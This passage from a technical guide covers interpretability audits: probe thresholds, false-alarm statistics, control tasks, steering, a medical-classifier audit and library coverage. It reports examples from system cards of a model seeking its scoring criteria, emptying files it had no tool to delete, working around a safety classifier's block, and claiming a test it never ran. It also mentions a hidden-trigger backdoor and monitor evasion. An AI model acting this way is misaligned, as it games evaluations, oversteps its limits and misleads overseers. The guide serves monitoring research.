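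6. Run control tests on any concept that still looks important.

### Setting thresholds on ordinary inputs

To get a false positive rate of 1% on real conversations, the auditor runs the probe on ordinary conversations and sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of their scores. A threshold halfway between the scores of the positive and negative examples doesn't control this rate.

When a probe's threshold is set so that 1% of a sample of ordinary conversations score above it, the sample size determines how precisely the true rate is known. With 10,000 conversations, 100 score above the threshold, and the true rate is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. With 500 conversations, only 5 do, and the true rate could be from about 0.3% to 2.3%. Setting a threshold for a rate of 0.01% with the same relative precision as the larger sample gives would take a million conversations.

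Ordinary conversations can also contain the concept. If 3% of them do, a threshold that flags only 1% of them misses at least two thirds of the conversations that contain it. The auditor should read the highest-scoring conversations and remove any that contain the concept before setting the threshold.

A threshold set at the 99th percentile of ordinary conversations will flag about 1% of them even if the probe detects nothing meaningful, so 100 flags in 10,000 conversations are not a finding on their own. The auditor needs either a flag rate clearly above 1% or flagged conversations that actually contain the concept.

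### How many of the alarms are false

At a false positive rate of 1%, 33,000 probes raise about 330 false alarms on a single input. A typical input contains few of the concepts. Chunks of text in Guide Labs' FineWeb library averaged nearly 15 labels, and probes that catch 95% of 15 concepts raise about 14 correct alarms, or 4% of all alarms. Over 10,000 inputs, the probes would raise 3.3 million false alarms, which would take more than 9,000 hours to read at ten seconds each.

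A single probe has the same problem when its concept is rare. The share of its alarms that are correct, called its precision, is

precision = tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π))

where π is the share of inputs that contain the concept, t is the share of those that the probe catches, and f is its false positive rate. Suppose a concept is present in 1 of 1,000 inputs, and the probe catches 95% of cases with a false positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 contain the concept and the probe catches 95 of them. It also fires on 999 of the other 99,900. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms are correct, or about 9%.

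This probe is unusually good. Its AUROC is 0.998 if the scores of positives and negatives follow bell curves of equal width. In the AXBENCH tests, difference-in-means probes at one layer had an average AUROC of 0.948. Under the same assumption, a probe with that AUROC would detect only about half the positives at a false positive rate of 1%.

### Correcting for many tests

Raising the thresholds removes false alarms but also loses real cases. The table continues the example above, with the same bell curves and a concept present in 1 of 1,000 inputs.

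| False positive rate per probe | False alarms per input from 33,000 probes | Cases caught | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 330 | 95% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 33 | 81% | 45% |
| 0.01% | 3.3 | 60% | 86% |
| 0.00015% | 0.05 | 24% | 99% |

The last row uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of tests. To keep that chance at 5% per input, each of the 33,000 probes can have a false positive rate of at most 0.05/33,000, or about 0.00015%. The correction limits false alarms as intended, but the probe now misses three quarters of the cases it should detect.

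Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict rule in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (1995). It limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, instead of the chance of having any. Each alarm first gets a p-value, which here is the share of ordinary inputs that score at least as high on the same probe. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

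p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq/m

and reports the k concepts with the smallest p-values. Here q is the acceptable share of false alarms. With q at 10% and 33,000 probes, an input that contains 15 concepts gets all 15 reported if their p-values are below 0.000045. That is 30 times more lenient than Bonferroni. If only one concept is present, its p-value has to be below 0.000003, so the rule helps little with an isolated concept.

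These p-values also put all the probes on a common scale for ranking, but the number of ordinary inputs limits how small they can be. Ten thousand inputs are too few to distinguish an event that happens once in 10,000 inputs from one that happens once in a million. Reaching the Bonferroni threshold above would take at least 660,000 inputs.

Testing fewer concepts often lets each probe catch more cases. If the auditor names 50 serious concerns before the run, the Bonferroni rate for those is 0.1%, and each probe in the example catches 81% of cases instead of 24%. The auditor has to choose them before seeing the results, because picking the 50 most alarming concepts afterwards amounts to testing all 33,000.

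A second check can also help more than a stricter threshold. Suppose a language model reads every alarm from the probe with the 1% rate and confirms 90% of the correct alarms and 5% of the false ones. About 86 of the 95 correct alarms and 50 of the 999 false ones remain. The combination catches 86% of cases, and 63% of its alarms are correct. Both figures are better than those for the 0.1% threshold. As with two automatic labellers, the gain depends on the two methods making different mistakes.

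Comparing two releases of a model raises the same problem. Suppose a concept's probe fires on 100 of 10,000 conversations with the old release and 150 of 10,000 with the new one. If nothing changed, a difference at least that large would have a probability of about 0.16% for any one concept, so about 50 of 33,000 concepts would show one by chance. The auditor can repeat the comparison on new conversations for only the concepts with the most promising differences.

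### When probes fire together

The average of 330 false alarms per input holds whether or not the probes are related, but related probes tend to raise false alarms on the same inputs. If the library consisted of 1,000 groups of 33 identical probes, an input would trigger about 10 groups, and the 33 alarms from each would count as one finding.

The auditor can find such groups by measuring how often each pair of probes fires on the same ordinary inputs. The auditor can also remove one concept's direction from another's vector. Suppose the vectors for "deception" and "flattery" are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and an answer is represented by (5, 0). It scores 5 for deception and 4 for flattery. Removing the deception direction from the flattery vector leaves (0, 0.6), which gives the answer a score of 0, so there is no evidence of flattery beyond what the deception probe already measures.

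The Bonferroni correction is too strict for related probes, since 1,000 groups of identical probes amount to only 1,000 tests, however many probes each group contains. Instead, the auditor can record the smallest p-value that any probe gives on each ordinary input, then choose the cut-off that only 5% of these values fall below. This accounts for correlations between probes without modelling them. The method suits a library of rare behaviours such as deception, but not a library of topics, because every ordinary text has a topic that some probe may correctly detect.

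### When the inputs change

A threshold set on English chats may fail on code or Chinese, even on the same model. If the new inputs shift a probe's scores upwards by one standard deviation, a false positive rate of 1% becomes about 9%. Separate thresholds for each language and type of task reduce the problem. The auditor also needs to check the thresholds again when the typical conversation length changes.

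A probe's precision can change even when its true and false positive rates stay the same. If the concept in the earlier example becomes ten times as common, the share of alarms that are correct rises from 9% to 49%. An auditor therefore can't assume that precision measured on a test set in which half the examples are positive, or on an earlier group of users, still applies.

### Random labels as a control

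A probe that passes its tests may have mostly learned the task by itself instead of reading anything from the model. John Hewitt and Percy Liang designed a control for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can succeed at this task only by memorising which word has which label.

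They define selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with 92% accuracy on the real task and 60% on the control has a selectivity of 32 points. If it reached 88% on the control, its selectivity would be only 4 points, and memorisation could account for most of its success. Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, and found that those built from small neural networks had low selectivity. Linear probes were about as accurate on the real task and memorised less.

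The Toronto team's test with random labels was weaker than Hewitt and Liang's in one respect. It labelled each sentence at random, which left no rule that a probe could apply to new sentences, so accuracy fell to chance. To copy Hewitt and Liang's design, an auditor could assign a random label to each character's name and label every sentence by its main character. A probe that does well on new sentences would then have memorised the label for each name.

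### Random concepts and TCAV

Kim and colleagues' method, called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors or TCAV, measures whether a concept influences a classifier's output. It asks how much the score for a class, such as "zebra", would change if the activations moved slightly in the concept's direction. For image x, this sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the activation at the chosen layer, v is the concept vector, and h is the rest of the network, which turns the activation into the score for "zebra". The gradient ∇h lists how fast that score rises as each number in the activation increases. The TCAV score of a concept is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive.

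Suppose the gradients for four zebra pictures are (2, 1), (1, −2), (3, 0) and (1, 1), and the vector for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivities are 2.0, −1.0, 1.8 and 1.4. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. This score isn't enough to show that stripes matter, because a meaningless vector, (0.8, −0.6), gives sensitivities of 1.0, 2.0, 2.4 and 0.2, and a score of 1. The opposite vector scores 0. Extreme scores like these are common when the gradients of a class point in similar directions.

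To guard against this, Kim and colleagues used a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score across repeated training runs differs from 0.5, the value expected of a direction with no consistent effect. Vectors fitted on unrelated pictures show how far scores can stray from 0.5 by chance. A large library also needs a correction for the number of tests, since 33,000 meaningless concepts would produce about 1,650 false positives at the usual 5% level.

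TCAV counts only the sign of each sensitivity, so a tiny effect on every picture scores higher than a large effect on 90% of them. It also measures only the effect of very small changes. If a classifier already labels a picture "zebra" with very high confidence, strengthening the stripes slightly may barely change its output, even though removing all the stripes would change the label.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

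A model can represent a property without using it for the behaviour under audit. Testing for use requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes the activations and observes what the model does. To remove a concept whose vector v has length 1, the researcher subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

If removing a direction makes the behaviour disappear, the direction probably matters. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the model may still hold the same information along another direction. The researcher should also remove or add random directions of the same size, because any large enough change can disrupt a model.

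A direction that steers a model effectively may not represent the intended concept. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) compared several steering methods on 11 tasks and four models. Two learned their directions by fine-tuning on example answers. These directions steered the models effectively, but as probes they detected the concepts only slightly better than random directions.

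On several tasks, Hsu and colleagues could even steer with a random direction or a single neuron in each layer, though usually less well than with a probe's vector. Their method changes an activation h to

h + (c · [h, 1])d

where d is the direction and [h, 1] is the activation with a 1 added at the end. Training adjusts c, which sets the strength of the change for each token. Much of the information about when to intervene can therefore lie in c, while d carries little meaning of its own. The reverse also happens, since the linear probes in AXBENCH detected concepts well and steered poorly. An auditor who wants to claim that a model both represents a concept and acts on it needs evidence from both kinds of test.

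Anthropic ran such tests on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to study destructive actions, such as deleting files that the user had not asked it to delete. The researchers cut off real transcripts just before the destructive step and had the model continue from there many times while they added different vectors to its activations. Vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more likely, and vectors for negative emotions made them less likely.

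Strengthening features that indicated rule-breaking had mixed effects. In some contexts it encouraged the action, while in others it made the violation more prominent to the model, which then became cautious or refused. A high score on such a feature can therefore be a sign that the model is breaking a rule or that it has recognized a violation, and the auditor has to read the transcript to find out which.

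### MONET, a complete audit of skin-image classifiers

An audit of skin cancer classifiers shows most of these steps in practice. It uses MONET (Medical Concept Retriever), which is roughly a CLIP for skin images, trained on 105,550 images with accompanying text from medical papers and textbooks. MONET scores how well an image fits any term a doctor can name, such as "ulcer" or "asymmetrical". It doesn't use the classifier's activations, so the audit compares the classifier's mistakes with what the images contain.

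The developers first checked MONET's scores against 1,645 images with human concept labels. For the 21 concepts with at least 30 positive images, its average AUROC was 0.766, compared with 0.692 for both CLIP and a network trained on human concept labels. University of Washington's *MONET helps paint a clearer picture of medical AI systems* (2024) describes MONET only as comparable to such networks. An AUROC of 0.766 is too low to trust the score of a single image, but the audit compares thousands of images, and random errors largely cancel out in the averages. MONET was also about equally accurate on light, medium and dark skin. If its accuracy had varied, an apparent difference between patients with different skin tones could have been a measurement error.

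The developers first audited the training data by comparing 10,091 malignant images with 61,151 benign ones from ISIC, the largest public collection of its kind. They tested 48 medical concepts and a short list of other properties, including pen marks, nails and hair. Ulcers and erosion were more common in the malignant images, as a doctor would expect. The concept most typical of benign images was "orange sticker", which the audit could find only because stickers were on the list. Doctors had used these stickers as markers mainly on children, whose lesions were mostly harmless, so a classifier could learn to treat a sticker as a sign that a lesion is benign.

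*Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models* also compares images from two hospitals and reports that the relation between a concept and malignancy can differ by source. Redness was associated with malignant lesions in the Barcelona images and with benign ones in the Vienna images. Among the 500 reddest images from each hospital, most were malignant in Barcelona and most were benign in Vienna. This second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 50% of all the Barcelona images were malignant but only 18% of those from Vienna. A benign majority in Vienna would be likely even if redness had nothing to do with cancer.

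The second part of the audit looked for concepts that explain a classifier's errors:

1. Sort the test images into groups that look alike.
2. Pick out the groups on which the classifier's accuracy is below average.
3. Compare each of these with a similar-looking group on which the classifier does well.
4. Rank the concepts by how much more they appear in the group with many errors.

To test this method, the developers trained classifiers on data with a planted shortcut. All 500 malignant training images had a chosen concept, such as "crust", and all 500 benign ones lacked it. The test images reversed this relation. Over 100 trials with five concepts, the classifiers' average AUROC fell from 0.779 on validation images to 0.458 on the reversed ones. The developers then checked whether the planted concept appeared in the ranking for any group with many errors.

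| Planted concept found among the | With MONET | With CLIP | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 59% | 27% | 34% |
| Top 2 | 80% | 52% | 57% |
| Top 3 | 89% | 66% | 72% |

The last column roughly estimates how often random rankings would succeed, which rises with the number of groups tested. Each trial had about 20 groups with many errors, and a match in any of them counted as a success. If the rankings were random, independent and drawn from 48 concepts, the planted concept would come first in at least one of 20 groups in 1 − (47/48)²⁰, or 34%, of trials. CLIP's results are about what chance would give under these assumptions. MONET's are clearly better, especially for the top concept, but its 89% for the top three is less impressive than it first appears because random rankings would often succeed too.

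Finally, the developers applied the method to classifiers trained at one hospital and tested at the other. A classifier trained on images from Vienna had an AUROC of 0.885 there and 0.707 in Barcelona. In one group of images that MONET described with terms such as "erythema" (redness) and "salmon", the classifier misclassified 55 of 74 malignant lesions as benign. For a classifier trained in Barcelona, the AUROC fell from 0.844 there to 0.741 in Vienna. In its worst group, whose terms also included "red" and "erythema", it misclassified 103 of 197 benign lesions as malignant.

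Both errors are in the direction we would expect from the data audit if the classifiers relied on redness. But redness may be correlated with something else that differs between the hospitals, such as the camera or the lighting. A direct test would be to change only the colour of the images and measure the effect on the classifiers. Researchers still use MONET to find and label images by concept, according to *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models*.

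### What Anthropic probed before releasing its models

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on how the company tested the model, describes a procedure close to a library audit. The researchers started with a list of concepts that included reward hacking (getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended), unsafe behaviour, deception, awareness of being evaluated, and distress. An automated system built contrasting pairs of examples and used them to find autoencoder features for these concepts. The researchers also added features that had stood out in earlier investigations.

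During training, the researchers regularly sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation. They flagged a transcript if any of these values was in the top 1% for that feature on a calibration set. With 50 unrelated features, this threshold would flag about 39% of ordinary transcripts, so most of the work comes after flagging. Claude sorted the transcripts into clusters, and the researchers discarded clusters in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction about it. People then reviewed the most worrying ones.

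In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for the criteria that would decide its score, while a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active. In another, the model had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Anthropic fixed some of the training problems it found this way. It did not train the model directly on the feature activations, which could have taught the model to avoid activating the features without changing its behaviour.

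A feature's name can suggest more than the evidence supports. In one session, a safety classifier blocked the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script, and the model planned a way around the block. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired, although the text mentioned none of these. But a tool that describes activations in words indicated that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the circumvention, not a belief by the model that it was doing something wrong.

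Later in the year, Anthropic used a method that doesn't depend on a preset list of concepts. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a network that turns the activation at a token into a short text. A Claude-based investigator reads these texts alongside the transcript and looks for places where the model's internal state differs from what it wrote. In one coding session, the model claimed to have tested a game strategy, while the texts described an experiment that it had never run.

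The investigator mostly examined transcripts from an early version of the model that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so the results don't show how often such internal states occur in ordinary use. The method would also miss a model that behaves well while planning something else. The descriptions can be wrong in their details. In the April card, Anthropic warned that a similar tool's descriptions may include made-up details, and gave more weight to ideas that recurred across several tokens. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's November card for Claude Fable 5.2 also has a section on the model's internals.

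### What it costs to keep the probes running

A linear probe adds little computation. A dot product between two vectors of length d takes about 2d operations, so C probes at one layer take about 2Cd operations per token. Running the language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or about 16 billion for Llama-3-8B. The table shows the probes' computation as a share of the model's.

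| Concepts | One layer | Five layers | All 32 layers | Memory per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 171 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.3% | 1.4 MB |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 8 MB |
| 33,000 | 1.7% | 8.4% | 54% | 270 MB |

Running even 33,000 probes is practical at one layer, but running them at every layer would add half as much computation as the model itself uses. Probes add proportionally more computation to small models. For GPT-2 medium, which has about 355 million parameters, 1,000 concepts at five layers add a little under 2%. Starting the extra calculation also takes time, regardless of the library's size. With 100 concepts, the probes slow the same model's text generation by about 1.2%, although they add only 0.17% to the arithmetic.

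Reviewing the alarms costs far more than computing the probe scores. Suppose 1,000 probes, each with a false positive rate of 0.01% per conversation, monitor a million conversations. They would raise about 100,000 false alarms. At ten seconds per alarm, people would need 278 hours to review them, which would cost about $5,600 at $20 an hour. Long transcripts of coding sessions would take much more than ten seconds each.

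## Measuring how much the library covers

The number of probes in a library is a poor guide to how many relevant concepts it lacks. Atlas has more than 3,700 concepts from three branches of mathematics and only 8 for alignment, so a smaller library could easily be better for an audit of deception. An auditor can also lengthen a list without covering anything new, for instance by replacing "dog" with the names of 120 breeds.

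The number of features an autoencoder finds can depend on the size of its dictionary. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares this to measuring a coastline, whose measured length grows as the ruler gets finer. In its tests on small networks, a weak penalty on active features let the count keep rising as the dictionary grew, because the autoencoder split single features into finer pieces. The count levelled off when the penalty was strong enough.

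Coverage is the share of the relevant concepts, in a stated test set, that have an entry in the library:

coverage = test concepts with an entry / all test concepts

Suppose an auditor collects 200 reports of chatbots misbehaving and writes down the concept needed to detect each problem. If 60 of these concepts exactly match the name of a library entry, coverage is 30%. It rises to 55% if synonyms count, and perhaps to 75% if a broader entry counts, such as "deception" for "leaving out a known side effect". The last figure can overstate coverage, since a probe for deception may miss omissions. The auditor should therefore report the matching rule with the result.

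The size of the test set affects how precise the coverage estimate is. With 200 test concepts, a measured coverage of 55% has a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 62%. Someone who didn't write the library should write the test set, because a person who never thought of a concept will leave it out of both.

### A list of 38,400 concepts

Gong and colleagues measured the coverage of the long template-lens list they used as a baseline. Their test set has 2,400 prompts, each of which requires the model to use a concept that the prompt doesn't name. In one, the model has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To answer "event horizon", it presumably has to use the concept of a black hole first, so "black hole" is the target. The targets include people, places, organisations, diseases and abstract ideas, and all have names of two to four tokens.

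The list came from Open English WordNet, a dictionary database. The researchers removed adjectives, verb phrases, Latin species names and other unsuitable entries, which left 87,157 names. They ranked these by frequency and kept the top 38,400. A target counted as covered only if its exact name was on the list, apart from differences in capitals and spacing. By this rule, the list covered 25.7% of the prompts.

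They then tested whether the template lens could find the target from the model's activations. The lens ranked all the listed concepts together with the model's single tokens, and succeeded if the target was in the top ten at any of the middle layers. Because a target missing from the list can never succeed,

overall success = coverage × success on covered targets

For Llama-3.1-8B, the list contained the target for 25.7% of the 2,400 prompts (about 617). The lens found the target for 77.4% of those (478), so its overall success rate was 19.9%. The 1,783 prompts whose targets were not in the list were certain to fail, and they account for about 93% of all failures.

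| Model | Overall success | Success on covered targets | Success after adding every target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.9% | 77.4% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22.2% | 86.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.0% | 81.7% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 21.9% | 85.2% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.5% | 91.4% | 80.8% |

For the last column, the researchers added any missing target to the list. The success rate more than tripled in every model but stayed below the rate for targets that were on the list from the start. Judging by these figures, the lens found 64% to 77% of the added targets, compared with 77% to 91% of the others. The missing concepts were therefore also harder to detect, so entries added to fill gaps in a library will probably work somewhat less well than the existing ones.

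The same multiplication applies to an audit with probes. If a library has entries for 60% of the relevant behaviours and its probes catch 80% of the cases of those behaviours, the audit finds about 48% of all relevant cases, assuming the behaviours are equally common.

The 25.7% figure is specific to this test. Counting synonyms would raise it, and a test set of everyday words would probably raise it much more. Gong and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may not represent the intended concept, since it could reach the answer another way. Some of the failures on covered targets may therefore not be errors in the lens.

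### How coverage grows with the list

The first 12,800 names on the list covered 10.8% of the prompts, and the next 25,600 added another 14.9 percentage points. Coverage rose by an average of 0.84 points per thousand names in the first part and 0.58 in the second. If the remaining 48,757 names continued at the second rate, the whole dictionary would cover about 54%. The true figure is probably lower, because the names become rarer further down the list.

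Adding names for known gaps should be more efficient than adding the next most frequent terms. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a public collection of files for the model Qwen3.6-27B, includes a list of 13,174 words and phrases and an extended version with 13,731. Some of the 557 additions came from a search for gaps, and others from sparse autoencoder features.

Gong and colleagues' own method, Concept Lens, doesn't use a fixed list of concepts. It uses a token-level lens to find words that the activations point to, such as "black". The model then completes each word into possible concepts, such as "black hole" or "black coffee", using the prompt as context. Concept Lens computes a vector for each candidate and compares it with the original activations.

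The table shows how often the target was among the candidates. The R-lens is a variant of the J-lens that works better in early layers. For the last column, the model proposed concepts from the prompt without a first word from either lens.

| Model | Fixed list | J-lens | R-lens | No lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.7% | 49.2% | 63.6% | 43.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 40.4% | 60.8% | 43.7% |
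| Qwen3-14B | 25.7% | 41.6% | 65.6% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 25.7% | 30.1% | 43.0% | 61.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 25.7% | 56.4% | 75.5% | 70.6% |

Across the five models, overall success averaged 36.6% with the J-lens and 54.5% with the R-lens, compared with 21.7% for the fixed list. Even the proposals made without a lens covered far more than the list, so much of the gain comes from letting the model read the prompt.

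Because the candidates come partly from the text, the method could be finding targets from the text alone, without detecting anything in the activations. To test this, the researchers took pairs of prompts with different targets and swapped their activations while keeping the candidates the same. The share of targets ranked among the top ten candidates fell from 71.1% to 1.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 65.3% to 10.9% in Qwen3-14B, where the effect was smallest. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the activations.

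Proposing candidates on demand makes audits harder to compare, because every input gets its own list. Coverage also depends on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers asked the same questions in three different forms, coverage with the J-lens ranged from 45.8% to 58.1% on Gemma-3-12B and from 2.8% to 14.0% on Qwen3-14B. The method is also slower, taking about 4.4 seconds per prompt on Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 0.56 seconds for the template lens. At those speeds, 10,000 prompts take about 12 hours instead of an hour and a half. An auditor could run the method on a sample of prompts and add the concepts it finds to a fixed library.

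### How much of a model's output the concepts explain

An auditor without a test set can instead measure how much of the model's behaviour the library accounts for. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a completeness score for this purpose:

1. Compute the concept scores of each input at one layer of the model.
2. Train a small network to rebuild the layer's activations from the concept scores alone.
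3. Feed the rebuilt activations through the rest of the model and measure its accuracy.

The completeness score is

η = (a_c − a_r) / (a_f − a_r)

where a_c is the best accuracy from the concept scores, a_f is the accuracy of the original model, and a_r is the accuracy of random guessing. If a model is 90% accurate, guessing gives 50%, and the concepts recover 80%, completeness is 30/40, or 0.75.

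Yeh and colleagues tested the completeness score on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Their algorithm found four concepts that together scored 0.97. If guessing gives 50% accuracy, the network could still classify about 89% of reviews correctly using only these concepts. Two concepts covered negative remarks, with frequent words such as "worst" and "not", and two covered mostly positive ones, with words such as "love" and "excellent".

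The network may also represent a film's genre or the reviewer's style, but the completeness score would hardly change if the library lacked both, because completeness measures only what the library contributes to one output. An audit of a general language model has no single output to measure, so the auditor would need to choose one, such as whether the model refuses a request.

A low completeness score is also hard to interpret. In another of Yeh and colleagues' examples, a model receives independent yes-or-no features, each present half the time, and outputs "yes" if an odd number of them are present. If there are ten features, a library that contains nine covers 90% of them but has a completeness of 0, because the missing feature can always reverse the answer.

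*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) recommends labelling more concepts when the score is too low. This is usually sensible, but the example shows that adding a useful concept may not raise the score until the other missing concepts are added too.

### Why meaningless concepts can score well

Concept scores can carry information unrelated to the concepts' names, a problem researchers call leakage. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) used CLIP to score CIFAR-10 images against random phrases from a dictionary, then trained a classifier on the scores alone. With 64 phrases, the classifier was 90% accurate at recognising the ten classes.

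Each score is the dot product of the image's vector and the phrase's vector, so it is a weighted sum of the numbers in the image's vector. Enough of these sums determine all the numbers. Suppose an image has the vector (3, 1), and two meaningless phrases have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The scores are 4 and 2. Half their sum is 3 and half their difference is 1, which recovers the image's vector. CLIP's image vectors have 512 numbers in this experiment, and as the number of random phrases approached 512, accuracy approached that of a classifier that uses the full vector.

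A large library can therefore get a high completeness score whatever its entries are called. *Concept Flow Models* proposes comparing the named concepts with the same number of random ones:

Δ = (accuracy with named concepts − accuracy with random concepts) / accuracy with random concepts

If the named concepts give 93% and random phrases give 90%, Δ is only 3.3%. The ConceptNet classifier for CIFAR-100 described earlier was 60.0% accurate, compared with 70.1% for the original model. Guessing gives 1%, so the classifier would score 0.85 on a scale like Yeh and colleagues'. Without a test on random phrases, we can't tell how much of that score comes from the 527 names.

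Scores for meaningful concepts can leak as well. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment in which a classifier had to tell odd digits from even ones using concepts for only two of the ten digits. If these were "3" and "4", true yes-or-no labels would allow about 60% accuracy, because the classifier would have to guess on the other eight digits. But the classifier received probabilities instead of labels and did much better. A faint resemblance to a 3, for example, can help distinguish a 5 from a 6.

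*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of leakage. In task leakage, a concept's score contains information about the answer that the concept itself doesn't provide. In inter-concept leakage, the score contains extra information about other concepts.

An auditor with human concept labels can measure task leakage directly. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one classifier on the true concept labels and another on the model's concept scores, then compares their F1. If the first classifier gets 0.60 and the second gets 0.85, the difference of 0.25 must come from something other than the named concepts. The paper repeats this comparison with more and more concepts, starting with those least related to the answer, because leakage is easiest to see with those concepts.

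### Which London boroughs had a feature

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues checked how many known things had a feature in the sparse autoencoders they had trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded the five features that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude described what each feature responded to, and a person judged whether the description referred specifically to the thing named in the prompt.

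The model could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. A missing feature therefore didn't mean that the model lacked the concept. A combination of broader features can also identify a specific thing. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify New York City.

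Templeton and colleagues then tested 100 to 200 names in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Whether a name had a feature depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training text. A name had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of features that ever fired. About 12 million features fired in the largest autoencoder, so a name needed to appear roughly once in 12 million words or tokens to have that chance. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an autoencoder with about a billion features that fire.

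The frequencies were approximate because the researchers searched for each name as a word, so the count for "lead" included uses of the verb. They also couldn't separate the effect of the model's training text from that of the autoencoder's, because the two were very similar.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) gives a simple explanation for the pattern. Suppose a concept present in a share p of inputs adds p to the training loss if it has no feature and λp if it has one, where λ is the penalty for using the feature. Adding the feature lowers the loss by (1 − λ)p. With λ = 0.2, a feature for a concept in 5% of inputs lowers the loss by 0.04, and one for a concept in 0.1% lowers it by 0.0008. Training therefore adds features for the most common concepts first.

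Researchers are now trying to reduce this bias. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes a training method that compensates for differences in feature frequency, so that the autoencoder learns rare features faster. It evaluates the method on artificial data with 16,384 known features and reports a separate score for the rarest quarter. Auditors could likewise report coverage of rare concepts separately, since a good average can hide a failure on them.

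### Subtracting what chance would cover

A larger dictionary can also appear to cover more just because it has more chances of a match. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on AlphaEarth, which represents places on Earth as lists of numbers. A class counted as covered if at least one feature separated it from the rest with an AUROC of 0.60 or more. Untrained dictionaries with random features covered an average of 16.3 of the 159 classes with 64 features and 133.4 with 1,024.

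Chance matches add up over many features, just as false alarms add up over many probes.

In a comparison of dictionaries of the same size and sparsity, a trained autoencoder covered 140 classes and an untrained one covered 120, so only 20 of the 140 are evidence that training helped. The original AlphaEarth embeddings covered 151 classes without any autoencoder.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) score sparse autoencoders for image models against human-labelled concepts. For each concept, they look for a small group of features that together fire on the images labelled with it. They measure the match with F1 and average it over the concepts. As a correction, they subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

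They also test the matches on pairs of images that differ in one property, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. The features matched to "striped belly" should fire only on the second. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to do worse on the image pairs, and the researchers recommend dictionaries of moderate size. An auditor who chose the dictionary with the highest coverage could therefore end up with less reliable features.

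### Weighting concepts by frequency or by harm

Coverage as defined above counts every test concept equally. An auditor can give concept c a weight w_c instead:

weighted coverage = Σ w_c over covered concepts / Σ w_c over all test concepts

Suppose a test set has four concepts, and the library lacks only the last one.

| Concept | Cases per 10,000 conversations | Harm per case | In the library |
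|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 600 | 0 | Yes |
| Travel | 300 | 0 | Yes |
| Flattery | 90 | 1 | Yes |
| Hiding a failed test | 10 | 50 | No |

Unweighted coverage is 75%. Coverage is 99% when weighted by the number of cases, because the missing concept, hiding failed tests, accounts for 10 of 1,000 cases. It is 15% when weighted by total harm, because hiding failed tests causes 500 of the 590 units of harm.

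The harm figures are judgements, so an auditor should publish them and check whether the conclusion still holds under other reasonable choices. Weighting by frequency suits a library for sorting documents by topic, but in a safety audit it gives too much credit for entries that nobody is worried about.

Completeness scores favour common concepts too. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that for a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no output, the main term of the score is

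½ + ½ Σ |E[h | c]| · P(c)

The sum covers inputs with the concept and inputs without it. P(c) is the share of inputs in each group, and E[h | c] is the group's average output, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as −1. Suppose a model approves a dangerous request only when a secret phrase is present, which happens in 1 of 1,000 inputs. A concept for the phrase predicts every output, so the term is 1. This is the most important concept in the audit, but it improves the term by only 0.001 over a concept unrelated to the output, which gives 0.999 because always guessing "no" is right 99.9% of the time.

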